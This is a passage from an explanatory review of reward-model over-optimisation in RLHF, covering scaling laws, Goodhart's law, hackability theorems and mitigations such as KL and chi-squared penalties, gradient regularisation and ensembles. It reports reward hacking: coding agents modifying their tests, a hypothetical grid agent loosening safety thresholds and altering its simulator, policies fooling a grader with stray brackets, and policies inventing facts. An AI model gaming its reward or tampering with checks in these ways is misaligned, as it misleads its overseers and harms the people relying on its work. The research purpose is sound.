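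Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger policies got worse sooner when trained against 4-billion-parameter judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps. With judges that answered directly, however, the largest policy peaked at step 450. The two studies also measured progress in different units, nats and steps, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to assume that policy size never matters.

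Gao and colleagues switched off the KL penalty in most of their PPO runs. When they turned it on, it raised the proxy reward that a policy reached at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Every run followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and a heavier penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on it, as stopping the training early would have done. With either method, somebody has to choose the stopping point, and the proxy reward doesn't show where it should be. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slowed the policy's drift, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

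Another option is to pause, collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers and train a new reward model. Suppose a developer divides a run of distance d into k equal stages, the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

> k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

In the PPO example with β = 0.4, using four stages instead of one would raise the gain at the 20-nat mark from 1.8 to 4.3 standard deviations. The higher figure is probably too high, because the extra gain comes from repeating the steep early part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short.

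### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data used to train the reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

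The proof treats alignment as selecting from a huge stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy picks among the relevant answers without using any information about their rewards, and the trained policy can use only the results of the M comparisons.

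The amount of comparison data sets one limit. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, of which a fraction p, or about 2pM, are relevant to the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about other answers, so choosing one of them yields no gain on average. At best, it can pick the highest of the relevant answers in the comparisons. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

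The divergence budget sets the other limit. A standard inequality from information theory bounds how much a policy's average result can change for a given divergence. Applied to bell-curve rewards, it shows that for any positive number t,

> gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so

> gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law.

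According to this theory, the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. The theory explains why gains run out, but not why gold reward then falls. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a proxy can't lower the gold reward on average. When gold reward falls in experiments, the proxy must be systematically overrating the answers the policy ends up choosing.

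In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label comparisons between answers. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it achieved at any n.

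For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The results convincingly rule out fast growth, but they are less clear on whether the peak grows with √(log M) or log M.

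Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained in batches of 600. The smallest data set therefore covered two prompts and allowed one update to the network, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Some of the measured benefit of more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

Either way, the returns from extra labels diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by 15%. The next tenfold increase adds 12%, and the one after that, to a million, adds 10%. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The fitted lines don't pass through zero, so the exact percentages would differ. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar in their reward models' accuracy. Doubling the number of human comparisons raised accuracy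 by about 1.1%, whereas doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it fits the policy directly to the comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the constraint on divergence for each combination of model size and loss function, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

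Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. Under loose constraints, policies did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse over the rest of it. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries do not fully explain it.

The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the divergence, has the same shape as the best-of-n law and fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. These results support using d, but they don't show that the logarithm is needed.

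The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. A policy trained with DPO is also its own reward model, since the change in an answer's log-probability serves as that answer's score. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, which could explain why size mattered here.

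The decline is possible because comparisons put few constraints on the policy. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities. A policy can therefore reach the minimum by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each of them 1% and the remaining 98% to C, which no labeller has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

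### DeepSeek-R1

A similar problem appeared in a full-scale system, *DeepSeek-R1*, whose second round of reinforcement learning used both program-checked rewards and learned reward models. For the helpfulness model, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also ensured that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, to guard against the usual bias towards length.

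Even so, when they trained against this model, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They found that more training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems because policies exploit them in long runs and retraining them takes a lot of compute.

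Unlike the gold-model experiments, the Codeforces result does not directly measure over-optimisation, because a helpfulness model is not meant to predict success in programming contests. People might have found the answers to everyday questions more helpful even as the programming got worse. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the fall to biases in the reward model but reports no human ratings that would settle the matter. The curve does show that the reward can rise while a model loses an ability its developers care about. The developers noticed this loss only because they had a separate test for programming. The limit of 400 steps is a practical choice for one model and one reward, and no scaling law predicted it.

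### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model is much more consistent than people are, and this can hide the peak. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on comparisons from crowdworkers and had crowdworkers judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased, as they had for Stiennon and colleagues. They then replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4, using a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did, but the decline disappeared. Anyone relying on that simulation would have greatly overestimated how long it was safe to optimise.

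Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's labels were too consistent to cause over-optimisation. A single human judgement differed from the majority of three 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. When they used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, over-optimisation came back. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues used a gold model whose labels were always consistent, and their policies still declined. More likely, inconsistency makes the reward model less accurate, so the policy's quality peaks earlier.

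The gold and proxy models may also share errors. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they warn that reward models may be correlated in ways that make the synthetic results misleading. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will raise both scores, which will look like an improvement.

One example from the experiment shows how far a gold score can be from good judgement. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55 and so counted as the best of the three.

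Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. Their gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition, which a person reading several stories would notice at once. They state that their gold rating is not an independent measure of human-judged quality.

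Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture a separate source of over-optimisation, the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same judgements would also have rewarded the trick, so the gold score would have kept rising. A policy may well start to serve people worse before its score peaks in a gold-model experiment.

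## Why does optimisation separate the proxy from what it stands for?

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still become unreliable once a policy trains against it, because training changes which answers the policy writes. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the same general pattern in monetary policy in the 1970s, where statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later divided Goodhart's law into four varieties: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these varieties.

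Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a reward model's scores contain random errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is probably a good answer with an error in its favour, so its score overstates its quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write answers longer than any the labellers saw.

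Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Informative answers, for example, tend to be both long and good. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer and raises its score without adding information. Unlike extremal Goodhart, this can happen at ordinary lengths.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent manipulates the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could.

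### What noise can do

Write X for the gold reward and Z for the noise, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, and the slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy. The noise is independent of X, so the covariance is just Var(X), while the variance of the proxy is Var(X) + Var(Z). If both averages are zero, an answer with proxy score s has

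> expected gold reward = s × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, the slope is 2/3. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected gold reward of 2, and the other point is, on average, error. Such a reward model would order about 80% of random pairs correctly. If the averages aren't zero, the slope applies to how far the score is above its average.

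The slope is always positive, so this kind of noise makes a policy fall short of its proxy reward but never makes it worse. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, so this noise cannot be the only cause. They attribute the early shortfall to noise and the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. By their formula, training new reward models during the run would delay the decline but leave the shortfall from noise unchanged.

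*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variety the easiest to overcome, because a developer can correct for it with Bayes' rule. Multiplying every score by 2/3 gives predictions that are right on average but doesn't change the ranking. The correction changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a noise variance of 2, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.5. Their expected gold rewards are 1 and 1.33, so choosing by raw score picks the answer with the lower expected reward.

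Gold reward can also fall as the proxy score rises if the reward model's errors are larger for some answers than for others. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes errors with a variance of 4 on ordinary answers (those within one standard deviation of the average). Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the expected gold reward is about 0.9 for an answer that scores 2, 0.45 for a score of 3, and 0.3 for a score of 4. Excellent answers are so rare that nearly all the scores of 4 belong to ordinary answers with large errors.

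A simple correlation between quality and error would not make the gold reward rise and then fall. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out the case where the goal and the error are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c. The slope becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is positive whenever the error varies less than the goal. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the goal, the slope can be negative, but then optimisation does harm from the start. A rise followed by a fall requires the relationship between the two rewards to change during optimisation.

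### Answers unlike the training data

One possible reason that the reward model's scores separate from human preferences is that optimisation makes answers common that were rare in its training data, so the model has to extrapolate. Larger reward models slow this separation, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gradual improvement in robustness to unfamiliar answers. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment that distinguishes the effect of unfamiliar answers from other possible causes.

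*Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Moderately optimised answers may pass every test before that change.

The proxy may also leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) explains that this result assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a restaurant to illustrate the kind of limit involved. The restaurant can achieve only certain combinations of meals prepared and customer satisfaction. A kitchen with spare capacity can raise both, but once it is at full capacity, preparing more meals makes the meals worse.

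The same can happen in an answer of limited length, where every sentence of reassurance replaces a sentence of explanation. But early on, a policy usually has plenty of faults that training can fix without making anything else worse, so the trade-off should matter more as training goes on.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to answers that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while normal distributions have light tails.

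Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³. A policy can then raise its average proxy reward by more than 10 points by behaving almost exactly as before and occasionally writing an answer with a huge error:

| Size of the error | Frequency at the start | Frequency after training | Divergence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.1 |
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
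| Over 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |

The larger a response's error, the less often the policy has to produce that response to gain a given amount of average proxy reward. The divergence is roughly the response's new frequency multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more frequent it has become. As the error gets larger, the logarithm rises too slowly to offset the fall in frequency, so the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no divergence. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy's average gold reward doesn't change. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, by contrast, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats, by the bound that Aouad and colleagues use.

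Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to search, so this doesn't rule out heavy tails. But they found no evidence that the reward models commonly make enormous errors that a policy could exploit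 while staying close to the chat model.

The scores of a reward model with a limited input length can't have heavy tails, because there is a highest possible score. The theorem is still a useful warning if that maximum is very high. It doesn't apply to a verifiable reward that is always 0 or 1, even if the program checks answers badly. Where the theorem applies, it shows only that bad policies with high proxy reward exist close to the starting point, and training may not find them.

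If reward models have light tails, independent errors would not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails, unlike the open ones. Independence is still the least realistic assumption here, because reward models strongly favour length and agreement.

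When the proxy's error depends on the value of the goal, the weight of the error's tail no longer reliably predicts how optimisation will affect the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which large errors occur with low values of the goal. In their example, selecting for a high proxy reward drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

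### Running out of harmless improvements

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the gold reward can rise and then fall even without noise or unfamiliar answers. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Frequencies can't be negative, so the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it reaches a face, then turns and continues along that face. If the angle between the proxy and gold reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the gold reward rises along the first stretch but may fall after a turn.

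A prompt with three possible answers illustrates this. A needless refusal has a proxy reward of 0 and a gold reward of −1, a sound answer has 9 and 1, and a flattering answer has 10 and 0. The policy initially gives each answer a third of the time.

| Stage | Refusal | Sound | Flattering | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 0 |
| No refusals left | 0% | 47% | 53% | 9.5 | 0.47 |
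| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |

At first, training removes refusals, which improves both the proxy and gold rewards. After that, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by replacing sound answers with flattering ones. This erases the whole gain in gold reward, even though the reward model orders two of the three pairs correctly and is only slightly wrong about the third. Similarly, as a KL penalty weakens, the gold reward of the ideal policy under that penalty rises to about 0.39 and then falls back towards 0.

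Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending the gold reward with an unrelated one. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, and less often when the proxy was close to the gold reward. This percentage depends on their choice of environments and proxies, so it doesn't predict the rate for language models. They also proved that a developer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can stop optimising before the gold reward declines. In their experiments, this rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

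The geometry carries over to language models fairly well. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many RLHF methods treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action. Expected reward is then exactly a weighted sum of the answers' probabilities. The path that training takes is less certain. A network usually can't change the probability of one answer without affecting others, and it never quite reduces a probability to zero, so training follows a curve where the theory has a sharp corner. The stopping rule can't be used directly, because nobody knows the angle between a reward model and what people want.

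### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues ask whether an imperfect proxy could be safe however training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

> proxy reward of π₁ < proxy reward of π₂, but gold reward of π₁ > gold reward of π₂

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. It may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

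Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points together. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

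This changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 on the second proxy but is really worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic a tenth of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.1 and is worth 0.1, so the proxy ranks it above the more valuable robot. Language models act at random because they sample their answers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the policies under consideration include every small variation on some policy, then an unhackable proxy must either rate all the policies equally, which makes it useless, or rank them exactly as the gold reward does. The two rewards can be pictured as arrows in Karwowski's space of policies. Unless the arrows point the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies with a high proxy reward, or only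 nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain all the small variations on some policy.

For any finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the theorem needs, which excludes the case where all the policies lie on one line. The theorem has little practical use because its proof constructs the proxy from the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

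The impossibility result assumes only that a language model can shift probability slightly between answers in any direction, which a large network can probably come close to doing. The weak point is the strict definition of hackability, because training visits only some policies. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true order of a single pair of policies, even if no training run would reach either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals are also harmless. A policy with low proxy reward might solve climate change, but a robot that is learning to wash dishes won't find it.

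*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the gold reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower gold reward than the starting policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also less strict than the usual notion of over-optimisation. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gold reward starts to fall at 6.25 nats, but hacking under this definition begins only after 25 nats.

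Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to what a developer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition is still useful, because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will visit. They mention cases in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Their theorem shows that a safety argument for an imperfect reward model has to rely on some limit on the policies or the optimisation, which the reward model alone can't provide.

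### From disappointing to catastrophic

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would change with a sufficiently capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this much harm, because nobody would accept its code.

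They compare two baselines. An untrained policy is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over and lies there. A very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward does far worse, since it rearranges the world to suit a goal that nobody has. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

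> bits needed ≥ D / p

p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger, because the outcome with the highest reward may be impossible, so the reward must also identify a safe second choice, a safe third and so on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, and InstructGPT's rankings contained fewer than 1.2 million comparisons, though a reward model also learns about people from its pretraining text.

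The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of another. Reward models rely on the opposite, since they learn from some answers how to score others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays huge if each group is as hard to achieve as a single outcome. This condition is plausible for detailed histories of an energy grid, but less so for broad groups, such as all the histories in which the safety thresholds don't change.

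The theorem also assumes that the agent understands its environment and fully maximises the proxy, which isn't true of a chatbot trained briefly under a KL penalty. And if an outcome is just the text of an answer, the policy can produce it reliably, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The argument therefore applies better to capable agents that act in the world for long periods.

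Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be worthwhile. However little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some degree of optimisation beat the untrained baseline, provided that the best untrained policies aren't all equally good in practice. The proof doesn't show how to find either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* shows that, in its models, catastrophic proxies exist even when developers can enforce strong tests of alignment, but it doesn't show that such proxies are likely. Estimating their likelihood would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce.

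## What keeps over-optimisation in check?

Developers can delay over-optimisation and raise the quality a policy reaches before it begins, but no remedy has reliably eliminated it. Some remedies restrict how far or in which direction the policy moves. Others lower the reward for answers the reward model may be misjudging, correct the reward model, or replace it with a judge that gives reasons.

### Staying close to the starting policy

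The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than early stopping, but training with no restraint can leave a model much worse than it was at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and scored the results with a larger one. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, and training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

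A penalty may also turn the decline into a plateau. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies for 600 steps under a light KL penalty. The gold reward never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, yet 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They credit the penalty for the plateau, but the evidence is thin because a run with a fifth of the penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, within the range of the runs with the full penalty.

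The average gold reward also shows little about how the policies changed. Those trained against a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in response to 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95% before training. Those trained against a reward model built on Meta's Llama left 67–98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

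Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare answers much more heavily. Both are averages over the trained policy's answers. Writing π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one,

> KL divergence = average of log(π / π₀)
>
> chi-squared divergence = average of (π / π₀ − 1)

Suppose training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, making it 10 million times as likely. This adds about 0.16 to the KL divergence and about 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty would therefore be very large for a policy that exploits the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty ineffective.

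The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee about the gold reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations among the starting policy's answers, and write r for the correlation between them there. The proxy reward is then r times the gold reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r²). A policy with a chi-squared divergence of χ² can't shift the average of any quantity by more than √χ² of that quantity's standard deviations. Subtracting the most that the remainder could have contributed gives

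> gain in gold reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

If r is 0.8, the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations and the divergence is 9, the formula guarantees that the gold reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Above a divergence of about 11, it no longer guarantees any improvement. A developer can't apply the formula exactly, because calculating r requires the gold reward.

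In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the 0.27 variation between KL runs. The chi-squared penalty had a clearer advantage for agents that act over many steps, but there the results also depended on which behaviour the penalty compared. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting policy's choice of dose at every moment but give slightly less insulin each time, eventually pushing the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the choice of dose brought no improvement over the starting policy. Penalising changes in how often the patient reached each glucose level, together with the dose given there, reduced the harm score from about 73 to 48. For a chatbot that writes a single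 answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

A divergence penalty also holds back real improvements, because it applies to every departure from the starting policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to steer the policy away from unreliable scores. They argue that an exploit is often a narrow peak in the proxy reward. If a few stray brackets raise a wrong answer's score from low to high, two nearly identical answers have very different scores. Real quality seldom changes so abruptly, so at least one of the scores is probably wrong.

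Their method penalises the squared size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the reward changes as training adjusts the policy's parameters. This favours policies whose reward would change little if those parameters shifted slightly. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it and computes it again. In one experiment, this added about 0.09 seconds to each training step, which already spent 7.4 seconds generating answers.

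Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularisation with a KL penalty on everyday instructions, tuning the strength of each. Their 3-billion-parameter starting policy beat the reference answers 26.3% of the time. Training raised this to 44.2% without any restraint, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. For a model half that size, the two methods differed by only 1.6 percentage points. The language model GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the experiment can't reveal errors in its judgements.

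A second experiment used school maths problems, whose known answers provided an outside standard. A small language model graded the solutions and was given the correct answers, but policies still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Without a KL penalty or gradient regularisation, one policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

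Ackermann and colleagues found a similar benefit from regularly resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, which lets the policy drift much further. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter summariser's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, a series of resets has the same ideal policy as a single run with a weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty matched the result. They think resets help because training continues long enough after each one for the policy to settle on a flatter peak. Of the four models they tested on this task, only a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from resets.

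They warn that gradient regularisation could lead a policy towards a flat but wrong peak. For example, a reward model that gives slightly higher rewards to longer answers everywhere has no sharp peak to avoid. Still, the size of the gradient may help a developer decide when to stop training, since it rose as hacking began in their unrestrained runs.

### Pessimism

A developer can also train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score two answers, and the multiple is 0.5, the value that worked best for them:

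| | Plain answer | Strange answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 1.0, 1.5, 5.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | 0.92 |

The strange answer has the higher mean score because one model scores it far too high. The other two rules rank the plain answer higher. They can also reject an excellent but unusual answer if only one model scores it highly.

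Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores makes sense only if the scores share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five small reward models, reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, or 30% higher when the labels were clean. Using the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation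 but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced its performance.

These five models shared a pretrained network and their training data, and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that such models would make many of the same mistakes. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs. But when two reward models built from different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

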